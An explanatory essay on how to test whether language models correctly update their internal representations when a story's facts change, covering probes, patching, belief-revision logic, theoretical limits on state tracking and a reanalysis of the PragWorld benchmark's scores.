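# Testing whether a language model updates its internal state when facts change

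## What fidelity, expressiveness and malleability mean

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers make one by training a neural network on very large amounts of writing, adjusting the numbers inside the network, called parameters, until it predicts well. People then use the model on texts that were not in its training data, and many of these texts describe things that change. For example, a user might say that the oranges are in the garage and later add that they are now in the kitchen. If someone then asks where the oranges are, the model should answer that they are in the kitchen.

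Whether a language model answers correctly depends on what happens inside it between the text and the answer. As it reads, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations. To the extent that these carry information about the situation, such as which object is in which room, they make up the model's internal state. Fidelity is how accurate that state is. Expressiveness is whether it is rich enough to distinguish the situations that matter. Malleability is whether it changes correctly when new information arrives. Malleability is hard to test because a test has to cover the model before and after the change, and because several different faults inside the model can lead to the same wrong answer.

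### How a transformer reads a text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one.

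These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. The vector after a layer is the vector before it plus the outputs of attention and the MLP. Researchers call this running total at one position the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers, where whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

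Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the model cannot revise earlier activations when a later sentence changes a fact. For example, a text might begin with "The oranges are in the garage" and state several sentences later that Noah moved them to the kitchen. The activations at "garage" depend only on the text up to that word, so they are the same whether or not Noah moves the oranges. Every later position can still draw on them, including the one where the answer begins.

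So an update in a transformer leaves the old fact where it was. The new fact enters the activations at later positions, and the model has to favour it over the old one. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) contrasts this with a symbolic reasoning program, which can delete a withdrawn premise from its list and recompute what follows. A language model must instead suppress a premise whose tokens are still in its context.

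The model also does not need to keep a running record of the world. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts in which someone puts objects into numbered boxes, removes them and moves them around. The models gathered the relevant facts at the last token, after the question had made clear which box it was about, rather than updating a full picture of all the boxes after each sentence. A search for the internal state therefore has to include the activations over the question as well as those over the story.

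The description needs a qualification for some recent hybrid models, such as Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, which combine attention with a recurrent state of fixed size. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) describes this state as a summary of the text so far, "updated in place" with each new token, so these models do overwrite something. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of memory separately in small versions of both models. They let a model read a context, kept only one kind of memory and then asked a question. The models retained 64 to 98 per cent of their usual accuracy at looking up exact items with only the attention memory, but their accuracy fell to zero with only the recurrent state. The location of the oranges is an exact item of this kind, so these hybrids probably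 also keep old and new facts side by side.

A model can get a fact from its context, which is the text in front of it when it answers, or from its parameters, which are fixed by training. For example, it gets the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris from its parameters, but it can only get the fact that Noah's oranges are in the garage from the context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a rough division of labour in which attention mostly routes information between positions, while the MLPs often retrieve facts stored during training.

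The two sources change differently. A new sentence alters the activations for the current conversation but not the parameters, so the next conversation starts without it. Further training or a direct edit to the parameters affects every later conversation. The sources can also conflict, as when a novel moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and a reader asks the model where the tower stands in the novel.

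### The three properties in a small example

In an example story, the oranges and the hammer start in the garage, and the milk starts in the kitchen. Then Noah moves the oranges to the kitchen. There are eight possible arrangements of three objects in two rooms, and Noah's move changes the story from one arrangement to another.

Fidelity is how accurately the internal state matches the current facts. Before Noah's move, a state with full fidelity represents the oranges and the hammer as being in the garage and the milk as being in the kitchen. Afterwards, it represents the oranges as being in the kitchen and the other two as being where they were. Expressiveness is whether the internal state can distinguish all the situations that matter for the task. If the task is to give the room of any object on request, the state has to be different for each of the eight possible arrangements. Malleability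 is whether new information changes the state correctly and leaves everything else in it alone. Noah's move should change only what the state represents about the oranges.

The properties lean on one another, but it is possible to imagine a model that lacks one and has the other two nearly intact.

Suppose a model wrongly places the hammer in the kitchen on first reading. It can still represent any of the eight arrangements, and when Noah moves the oranges, it changes only their room. This model lacks only fidelity, because it is wrong about the hammer both before and after the move. A tester who checked only the final state could easily blame the update for the hammer's wrong location, even though the error was there before the update.

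Now suppose a model keeps only a count of the objects in each room. Its state can distinguish only four cases among the eight arrangements, because the kitchen can hold none, one, two or three of the objects. The kitchen count correctly starts at one and rises to two when Noah moves the oranges. The information in the state is true and up to date, but it cannot be used to find the oranges, and the state would not have changed if Noah had swapped the oranges with the milk. This model lacks expressiveness, which also makes it slightly less malleable. If the model is told only that Noah has put the oranges in the kitchen, it cannot determine whether the count should rise, because it has no record of where they were before.

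The model without malleability represents the opening description perfectly, and would do the same for any other arrangement, but it never updates that representation. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell explains a classification by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas that compares a map of the solar system with an orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts. The map shows which planet is nearest the Sun, but finding where the planets will be later requires the orrery. The model without malleability is like the map. Its fidelity is complete until Noah moves the oranges, then drops to two objects out of three, so it would get a perfect score on a test that used only texts in which nothing changes.

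A model can also fail at malleability by updating too much. When Noah's move puts the oranges in the kitchen, the model might wrongly place the hammer there too. It would still answer correctly when asked where the oranges are, so a test also has to ask about the things that didn't move.

A new sentence can change facts it doesn't mention, so "the rest" does not simply mean whatever the sentence leaves out. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) uses stories in which Mary picks up a football and then walks into the kitchen. The football is now in the kitchen too, although the sentence about her walk never mentions it. Liu wants states that update at the right events and persist through unrelated sentences, and points out that a single question at the end of a story tests only the final state.

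Not every paper uses the label "malleability". *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2026) uses it for what it tests with pairs of slightly different conversations, and calls it "complementary to fidelity and expressiveness". The paper also discusses injectivity, a mathematical requirement close to expressiveness. A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. A language model probably meets this strict requirement easily, because its activations have so many dimensions that changing one word will change some number somewhere. *PRAGWORLD* therefore uses a softer notion, based on how similar the activations for two conversations are. Expressiveness needs the same caution, because a difference in the tenth decimal place matters little if no later part of the model can detect it.

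Other researchers study much the same question under other names. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines entity tracking as maintaining and updating representations of states, locations and relations as a narrative unfolds. Park and colleagues place their work in the older tradition of belief revision, where a typical problem is whether a conclusion that has lost one of its supports still holds because of another. Guo, Fang and colleagues use the term in-context updates in *When Context Changes* (2026). They give a model successive values of one variable, such as a meal preference that changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean, and ask for the current one. If the model answers "gluten-free" after the change, it makes an old-value error, because it returns an earlier value of the right variable.

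### Probes and patching

A model's answers are only indirect evidence about its internal state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. To find out how a model produced an answer, researchers examine its activations with two main tools.

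A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a model's activations. For the oranges, they would run the model on thousands of short stories, save the activations at the end of each, and label each set with the room the oranges are really in. They would train the probe on most of the stories and test it on the rest. If it predicts the right room for the unseen stories, the activations carry that information. The probe has to be simple, typically a linear function, because a powerful one might compute the room from traces of the individual words, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model. Li and colleagues also try an equally simple function on the raw input. If that does just as well, the model has not contributed anything.

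Patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to see how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one about the city of the Eiffel Tower and one about the city of the Colosseum. The model normally completes the second with "Rome". They then rerun the second prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the first prompt. The model now completes it with "Paris", so the inserted activation carried enough information to change the answer. If the answer had stayed the same, the relevant information would have been somewhere else.

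The two tools establish different things. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives an example from an image model that counts objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the activations at the objects' positions with more than 90 per cent accuracy, yet patching those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but patching could change the answer from one object to two. This model processes images rather than sentences, but the gap between what a probe can read and what a network relies on is not limited to image models.

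### Three causes of a wrong answer

Suppose that Noah has moved the oranges, someone asks the model where they are, and it answers "garage".

The model may never have represented where the oranges were. The story names the garage more often than the kitchen, and the model could guess the garage for that reason alone. That guess would have been correct before the move, and with only two rooms a guess can easily be right, so even a correct answer to the earlier question would not quite rule out guessing.

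The error may instead be a failure of malleability in the strict sense, where the model represented the original fact properly but did not update it. In that case, the activations after the sentence about Noah still link the oranges to the garage.

The remaining possibility is that the model updated its internal state but did not use the update. Guo and colleagues found errors that fit this description, in which the model answered with an old value although a probe could still recover the current one from the activations. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" if it is readable but plays no causal part in the response, and "deployable" if it does play one.

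If a probe outputs "kitchen" after the move, that is evidence against a failed update, provided the probe detects which room the oranges are in and not just that the word "kitchen" appeared. Tang and colleagues trained separate probes to detect whether a text had mentioned an object at all, and those succeeded even where probes for the object's location did badly.

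## What counts as a correct update

To test whether a model has updated correctly, a researcher must first define the correct new state. Let x be a text and s(x) the situation at the end of it, such as which object is in which room. Let u be a new sentence and T(s, u) the situation that should hold after u is added in situation s. Let h(x) be the model's internal state after reading x. A decoder g, such as a set of probes with one for each object, turns that state into a description of the situation.

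The model has fidelity on the text x if

g(h(x)) = s(x).

It updates correctly on the new sentence u if

g(h(xu)) = T(s(x), u),

where xu is the text followed by the new sentence. Malleability is the extent to which the update equation holds in cases where the fidelity equation held beforehand. The restriction keeps earlier errors from counting against the update. Because T returns the whole situation, the model also has to leave the hammer where it was.

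The researcher has to fix the decoder g before looking at the test results. If someone fits a new decoder after each revision, the decoder may do the updating itself, and then nearly every model passes. A fixed decoder can wrongly fail a model that did update, if the model stores a room in one form when the text states it at the outset and in another form after a move. It therefore makes sense to train g on stories with and without moves, and to test it on different stories. Many tests use the model's answer instead of a decoder, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to update its state or updated it and then didn't use it.

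Under these definitions, perfect fidelity and perfect malleability are equivalent over all texts. The situation after the longer text, s(xu), is defined as T(s(x), u), so a model with perfect fidelity on every text, including the revised ones, also updates correctly every time. Conversely, a model that is right about every opening description, and then right about each change in turn, is right about every text.

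Fidelity and correct updating can differ if researchers measure fidelity only on texts in which nothing changes. They also differ if the claim is about how the model reached its new state. A model that gathers the facts only after the question, like those that Tang and colleagues studied, can satisfy both equations without tracking the situation from one sentence to the next. Whether such a model "updated" anything depends partly on what the word means, but the equations can't settle it because they compare only end points. To find out how the model reached its state, researchers have to intervene on the activations or add the same new sentence to different histories. The second method has roots in the Myhill–Nerode theorem of automata theory.

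### Counting correct updates

Suppose a researcher asks a model about each of 100 stories twice, once before a fact changes and once after. The model answers correctly before the change in 80 stories, after the change in 60, and both times in 50.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy after the change is 60 per cent. The conditional rate covers only the stories that the model got right before the change. It got 50 of those 80 right afterwards, or 62.5 per cent. The ten stories that the model got wrong before the change and right afterwards raise the accuracy but do not count towards the conditional rate, because the model had no correct state to update.

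The two figures are close here, but they can differ more. With the same totals of 80 and 60, the model could get anywhere from 40 to 60 stories right both times, so the conditional rate could be anywhere from 50 to 75 per cent. Readers can't calculate that rate if a paper reports only the two accuracies. The 20-point drop in accuracy is also a net change, because 30 stories went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right.

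Lucky guesses also complicate the conditional rate. If each story has two rooms, a model could score 80 by knowing the answer to 60 stories and guessing on the other 40. If it guessed again on those 40 after the change, it would be right on about ten of the 20 it had first guessed right and ten of the 20 it had first guessed wrong, which matches the bottom row of counts. The other 40 correct answers would then come from the 60 stories it knew, so its true rate would be about 67 per cent. Other explanations fit the same table. Using more rooms reduces the problem because a guess is then right less often.

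Comparing the conditional rates of different models is also risky. A weak model might be right at first about only 20 easy stories and then update its answers correctly on 18 of them, a rate of 90 per cent. That doesn't make it more malleable than the model in the table, which had to update its answers on many harder stories. A fairer comparison uses only the stories that both models got right at first.

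### Changes, corrections and withdrawals

So far T has simply stood for the correct new situation. What it should return depends on the kind of news that u contains.

Suppose a text begins by stating that, of the oranges and the hammer, one is in the kitchen and the other in the garage. A character called Ann then reports that the oranges are in the garage. It follows that the hammer is in the kitchen. Now the story can go on in several ways:

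- Noah moves the oranges to the kitchen. Nobody has touched the hammer, so both objects are now in the kitchen. The opening sentence was true at the time and has stopped being true.
- Ann was mistaken, and the oranges were in the kitchen all along. The opening sentence still stands, so the hammer must be in the garage.
- Ann takes her report back because she never looked. One object is in each room, but nobody can tell which is where.

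Depending on the continuation, the hammer is in the kitchen, in the garage, or in an unknown place, even though no continuation mentions it. The oranges are in the kitchen both after Noah's move and after the correction of Ann's mistake, so a test with questions only about the oranges cannot detect a model that treats corrections as moves.

Logicians have separate names for these operations. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, gave rules for revision, which adds a statement that may contradict earlier beliefs, and for contraction, which gives up a belief without adopting its opposite. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It*, argued that revision suits new information about an unchanged world, while a change in the world requires a different operation, which they called update. People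 who test language models tend to use "update" and "revision" for all three operations.

Katsuno and Mendelzon's distinction is clearest when the starting arrangement is uncertain. After Ann takes back her report, two arrangements remain possible. If Noah now makes sure that the oranges are in the kitchen, carrying them there if necessary, the hammer could still be in either room. But if Noah only looks and finds the oranges in the kitchen, the hammer must be in the garage. The right procedure is to apply an action to each possible arrangement and keep all the results, but to use an observation to discard the arrangements that conflict with it, as long as at least one is left.

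The rules of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson do not fully determine what to do about Ann's mistake. They treat beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything the sentences imply. After a revision, the set must include the new sentence and, unless that sentence contradicts itself, must be consistent. Accepting that the oranges were in the kitchen means giving up either the opening sentence or the conclusion that the hammer is in the kitchen. The rules permit either, because a conclusion has the same standing in the set as the statements it came from. Choosing between the two requires something extra, such as a ranking of beliefs by how firmly to hold them.

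*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that stores the reasons for each belief. When a reason is withdrawn, the program drops every belief that has no other support. The belief that the hammer is in the kitchen depended on Ann's report, so the program drops it when the report is withdrawn. It can then work out the new location from the opening sentence.

A plainer text could describe the same arrangement as Ann's story by stating outright that the oranges are in the garage and the hammer is in the kitchen. If a later sentence explains that the oranges were in the kitchen all along, the hammer belongs in the garage in Ann's story but stays in the kitchen in the plainer text. The function T in the formal condition therefore can't be right for both texts if its only input is the arrangement. For corrections and withdrawals, s(x) has to include what each fact depends on,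 which a decoder that reads only rooms would miss. It also has to represent the situation as the text supports it so far, since a model that put the oranges in the garage because Ann said so had read the story correctly. Withdrawals, which experiments on retraction study, also need a decoder that can output "unknown".

### Do these norms apply to language models?

Logicians wrote these rules for ideal reasoners and databases, and it is not obvious that they apply to a language model. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish the irrational, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which norms of rationality don't apply.

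Hofweber and colleagues base their argument on what beliefs are for. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Basic training on text shapes a model's internal states to predict that text, which often contradicts itself. They argue that a model with only this training therefore has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world, and need not be consistent. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the states a new function, and norms of consistency then apply. To measure how strongly such a model believes a claim, they propose dividing the probability that it affirms the claim when asked by the probability that it either affirms or denies it. For example, a model that would affirm a claim with probability 0.6, deny it with probability 0.2 and otherwise do neither has a strength of belief of 0.75.

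Hofweber and colleagues do not extend this to norms for changing beliefs over time. The usual norm is to adjust the probability of each claim on new evidence, following Bayes' theorem. They think it is unclear what would count as evidence to a system that does not perceive anything. In their view, retraining a model or editing its parameters is something that happens to it from outside. The resulting state ought to be consistent, but the change is not a rational response by the model.

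This is plausible for changes to the parameters and less so for new sentences in the context. Hofweber and colleagues accept that people get evidence from communication as well as from perception, yet their doubts about models concern only perception. A new sentence such as "Noah moved the oranges" looks a lot like testimony. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, treats written reports as second-hand evidence for models that learn from text. Wu instead questions what a correct update proves, arguing that a learner can arrive at the right probabilities without believing the content or having it available for general use.

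A tester can judge whether an update is correct without settling whether the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues mention a thinner sense of "rational", in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. The update equation requires only this sense. For example, someone who asks where the oranges are needs to know which room they are in now.

The question is harder to avoid when the new sentence may be false. The rules of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson always require accepting the new information. But if a user insists that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model that accepts this has arguably updated badly. To define T for such a case, the researcher has to decide how much the user's claim should count as evidence. Stories about Noah's oranges avoid this problem because the model has no other source of information about the oranges.

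### Limits on tracking changes in one pass

Even where the correct result is clear, a model may be unable to work it out over a long text without writing down intermediate steps. The difficulty depends on the kind of change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking tasks into levels. At the easiest level, variables receive a value once and keep it. At the next, a new value can replace an old one outright. At higher levels, variables interact, at first in limited ways and then without restriction.

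The sentence that puts the oranges in the kitchen replaces their old location with a new one. However many times the oranges have moved, the model needs only the last sentence that states where they went. The theoretical limits below therefore don't explain why a model would answer with an old location in such a story.

Swaps are harder because their effect depends on everything that came before. Suppose boxes 1, 2 and 3 hold the oranges, the milk and the hammer. If someone swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 2, then those of 2 and 3, the oranges end up in box 3. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, the oranges end up in box 2. Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation, and working out the overall result of a series of them is permutation composition. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, use permutation composition as their model case because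 a family of other tracking tasks can be converted into it when there are five or more objects.

Computer scientists describe the difficulty in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Two classes of problems matter here:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input, and each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on.
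- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve if the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length, using gates that take at most two inputs each.

Composing swaps is in NC1 because a circuit can merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of merging, and a million take 20. With few enough objects, shortcuts need only a fixed number of layers. With two objects, for instance, the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and *M²RNN* (2026) gives this as an example of a problem in TC0. Similar but more elaborate counting works for three and four objects. It fails for five because their permutations form a non-solvable group, which cannot be broken down into steps whose order doesn't matter. According to *M²RNN*, following the moves of a chess game and evaluating computer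 programs are at least as hard as the five-object problem.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) sets out the argument that transformers face a limit on state tracking. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-object problem is complete for NC1, which means every problem in NC1 can be converted into it. So if such a transformer could track five objects over inputs of any length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most researchers believe they are different, but this is a conjecture. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no family of TC0 circuits solves a version of the five-object problem.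 Transformers may be weaker than these circuits, so someone might prove the limit for transformers directly.

The conjecture still appears to be open in early December 2026, although AI systems settled many old questions in the field that autumn. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's list of results that OpenAI released in October, does not include it among 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply. Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof does not provide a technique for separating traditional classes such as P and NP.

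Still, it would be a mistake to treat the conjecture as good as proved. The same blog that published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on 3 December 2026 had reported in October that OpenAI had refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, another widely held belief about how hard certain problems are.

Even if the conjecture is true, the limit concerns arbitrarily long inputs. A model with several dozen layers has, in principle, more than enough to merge a thousand swaps in ten rounds. Li, Guo and Andreas found that transformers trained on permutations learned mechanisms that resemble this merging. The basic result also rules out only a model that is right on every input, so it does not predict how often a model will fail on randomly chosen sequences. *Ceiling of a Task* derives such a prediction, but has to assume that the problem is hard at almost every input length. In practice,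 training may limit a model at shorter lengths than any theorem does. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* notes that models learn shortcuts that work at the lengths they saw in training and fail on longer inputs. A test should therefore vary the number of changes, since success on five swaps may not carry over to 50.

A recurrent state does not automatically remove the limit. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that standard state-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, fall within TC0 just as transformers do, although they have a recurrent state and appear to be built for tracking. The researchers then made a small change that let each input alter how the old state is transformed into the new one. The modified network learned to compose permutations with a single layer, but they left open whether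 the design would be practical for large language models.

An ordinary transformer can get around this limit by reasoning in writing. If it writes out the contents of the boxes after each swap, each step requires only the last written arrangement and the next swap. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, so the amount of sequential computation grows with the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a transformer can solve the five-object problem at any length if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input. But the model can then look up the current arrangement in its own text, so a researcher who wants to know its internal state after one reading has to ask for the answer without letting it write anything first.

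## Tests that compare two versions of the same conversation

One way to test whether a model accounts for a changed fact is to write two versions of a conversation with a small difference between them. For example, someone asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the reply is no in one version and yes in the other. The tester gives each version to the model separately, asks a question about it, and checks whether the answers differ as they should. This requires only the model's answers, so it also works for models whose activations are not public.

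PragWorld, a benchmark by Vashistha and colleagues, uses this method to test malleability. In its main prompt, the model is instructed to answer "yes" or "no" on the first line and explain afterwards, so it has to answer before writing out any reasoning.

### How PragWorld works

The conversations come from two older datasets. GRICE contains computer-generated dialogues in which two people discuss who put which things in which room. CICERO contains everyday conversations, such as one between a doctor and a patient who has eaten unripe bananas. Vashistha and colleagues chose 44 conversations from GRICE and 33 from CICERO, and altered these 77 conversations by hand in seven ways.

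| Alteration | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Noah didn't leave oranges in the garage | Noah did |
| Variable substitution | The speaker left watermelons in the garage | The speaker left oranges there |
| Variable swap | A question about oranges gets a reply about watermelons | A question about watermelons gets a reply about oranges |
| Quantity change | Two strawberries are in the backyard | Three are |
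| Quantifier change | All grapefruits are in the playroom | Some are |
| Logical connective change | Jack put apples and oranges in the backyard | Jack put apples or oranges there |
| Inconsistent data | A birthday cake has fifty candles | The cake changes colour whenever someone claps |

Each conversation comes with a yes-or-no question, such as whether Jack put the limes in the bedroom. One researcher wrote the correct answer, another checked it, and they kept the item only if they agreed.

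Some of the answers depend on how people usually talk. In PragWorld, "some" means "some but not all", as it usually does in conversation, although it is also logically true that some of the grapefruits are in the playroom when all of them are. "Or" means one or the other but not both. If Jack put apples or oranges in the backyard, nobody can tell whether the apples are there, and a yes-or-no format doesn't allow the answer "unknown". A model might therefore lose points on these items because it interprets a word differently, even if it registered the change.

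The handmade set has 500 conversations, and a larger synthetic set has 2,114. To make the synthetic set, the researchers had GPT-4 write new conversations modelled on 104 seeds, used simple programs to alter them, and generated questions from templates, such as "Did Lucas place all apples in the kitchen?" They then added the correct answers by hand. If a conversation mentions enough people, objects or rooms, the swapping program picks ones that are not central to it, so that the answer cannot change.

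Vashistha and colleagues report several scores. Flip accuracy is the share of correct answers on conversations altered in a way that should change the answer. Invariant accuracy is the share on conversations altered in a way that should not. Robust accuracy is stricter, because a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers correctly about the original and every altered version.

They tested ten models from 2023 and 2024, including these five. The figures are percentages on the handmade set, and the last two columns give accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and "no", respectively.

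| Model | Original | Altered | Flip | Invariant | Robust | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.43 | 70.90 | 71.94 | 69.23 | 42.86 | 52.71 | 93.72 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.57 | 74.13 | 74.10 | 74.36 | 48.98 | 66.06 | 86.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.49 | 72.14 | 74.82 | 70.33 | 48.98 | 54.87 | 94.62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.98 | 48.76 | 55.40 | 45.05 | 14.29 | 10.83 | 95.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.31 | 64.18 | 56.12 | 68.50 | 22.45 | 93.50 | 28.25 |

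No model in the main comparison reached a robust accuracy of 50 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B did best among four larger models in the supplement, with 61.22 per cent. Scores were higher on the synthetic set, where GPT-3.5 reached 67.21 per cent. Much stronger models have come out since, so these numbers are weak evidence about what models can do in late 2026 and are more useful for working out what the scores measure.

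### Why robust accuracy is low

The models did about as well on the altered conversations as on the originals, which suggests that small alterations don't confuse them. For eight of the ten models, the two accuracies are within 2.5 percentage points of each other. The smallest Qwen model did almost nine points better on the altered versions. Phi-3.5-mini did 4.4 points worse on them, about the size of the sampling error for a test with so few originals. Robust accuracy is low largely because a model has to answer several questions correctly to get credit for one conversation.

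The expected share of groups answered entirely correctly depends on how many versions each conversation has. Phi-3.5-mini's percentages are consistent with 77 correct answers on 98 originals, 298 correct answers on 402 altered versions, and 48 of the 98 groups entirely correct. Since 98 and 402 add up to 500, the paper's "500 altered conversations" appear to include the originals. There are also more originals than seeds, perhaps because some seeds come with more than one question.

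On these counts, each original has about 4.1 altered versions. If Phi-3.5-mini's errors were independent of one another, its robust accuracy would be roughly

0.7857 × 0.7413^4.1 ≈ 0.23,

or 23 per cent. Vashistha and colleagues do not make this calculation, which treats all groups as the same size. The expected figure would be somewhat higher if the sizes vary. Still, the actual figure of 49 per cent is about twice as high, so the errors cluster by conversation. The model made 125 errors in total, and all of them fall in 50 of the 98 groups, an average of 2.5 errors in a group of about five.

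This clustering suggests that the errors often come from something the versions share, such as the question, more than from the words that differ. For example, some questions ask whether a character is sure about something, such as where the apples are. According to a breakdown in the supplement, GPT-3.5 got all 33 of these questions right when the correct answer was "no" and all 57 wrong when it was "yes", so it apparently answered "no" every time. Those 57 questions account for 39 per cent of its 145 errors on the handmade set. If someone changes the number of strawberries in a conversation with one of those 57 questions, GPT-3.5 will probably get both versions wrong for a reason unrelated to the change.

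Pronouns don't seem to be the main problem. In a sample of answers the researchers checked, GPT-3.5 was right in 47 of 71 cases (66%) where it had to work out what a pronoun referred to, and in 72 of 129 cases (56%) where it didn't.

### What the other scores can hide

Several models are strongly biased towards one answer. Llama-3.2-1B is right on 96 per cent of the questions whose answer is "no" but only 11 per cent of those whose answer is "yes", so it must be answering "no" to almost everything. Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly answers "yes".

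Flip accuracy can be misleading because it counts only the answer to the altered version. A model that always answers "no" is right whenever an alteration changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no". Llama-3.2-1B has a flip accuracy of 55 per cent and an invariant accuracy of 45 per cent, but these scores don't establish that it is better at noticing changes than at ignoring irrelevant ones. A more useful score would count the answer-changing pairs in which the model gets both versions right, since a model that always gives the same answer would score zero.

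Invariant accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a model that is right about the original and misses an answer-preserving alteration will still be right about the altered version. The published percentages fit 139 answer-changing and 273 answer-preserving items. These add up to 412, ten more than the 402 altered versions, so the categories may overlap slightly. About two thirds of the alterations therefore don't require the model to change its answer.

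Robust accuracy avoids both problems to some extent. It also gives something close to the conditional rate, which counts only cases where the model was right before the change. Phi-3.5-mini answered 77 originals correctly, and for 48 of them (62 per cent) it also got every altered version right. But robust accuracy falls as the number of altered versions per original grows, so it can't be compared between benchmarks where that number differs. If errors were independent, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracies would give a robust accuracy of 58 per cent with one altered version per original and 4 per cent with ten.

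The preference for one answer also complicates the gains from fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a particular task. Vashistha and colleagues fine-tuned eight of the models on the synthetic set and tested them on the handmade one. Robust accuracy rose for all eight:

- Llama-3.2-3B improved from 20.41 to 48.98 per cent.
- Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 22.45 to 47.96 per cent.
- Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48.98 to 59.18 per cent, the highest score after fine-tuning.
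- Phi-3.5-mini improved from 48.98 to 52.04 per cent, which is a difference of three conversations.

Fine-tuning also raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on "yes" questions from 17 to 64 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "no" so often that it could rarely answer every question correctly in a group with several "yes" answers. Much of its improvement could come from answering "no" less often, rather than from better tracking of who put what where. The fine-tuned models also received a different prompt, which asked for a label without an explanation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

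### Contrast sets and other forerunners

Before PragWorld, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed scoring groups of similar texts together to address the problem of shortcuts. Test questions often come from the same process as the training data, so a model can do well by learning accidental patterns found in both. For example, in one dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the word "cat" almost never appears in examples where the second sentence does follow, and a model can use that pattern without understanding either sentence.

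A contrast set is a group of versions of one test item, with small edits that usually change the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues wrote such sets for ten datasets. They defined contrast consistency, also called robust accuracy, as the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original.

Their results on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, resemble PragWorld's. The model RoBERTa scored 86.1 per cent on the original test, 71.1 per cent on the edited items and 59.0 per cent on consistency. There were almost five edited items per set, so if errors were independent, consistency would have been only about 17 per cent. This kind of clustering therefore also occurs outside conversations about moving objects.

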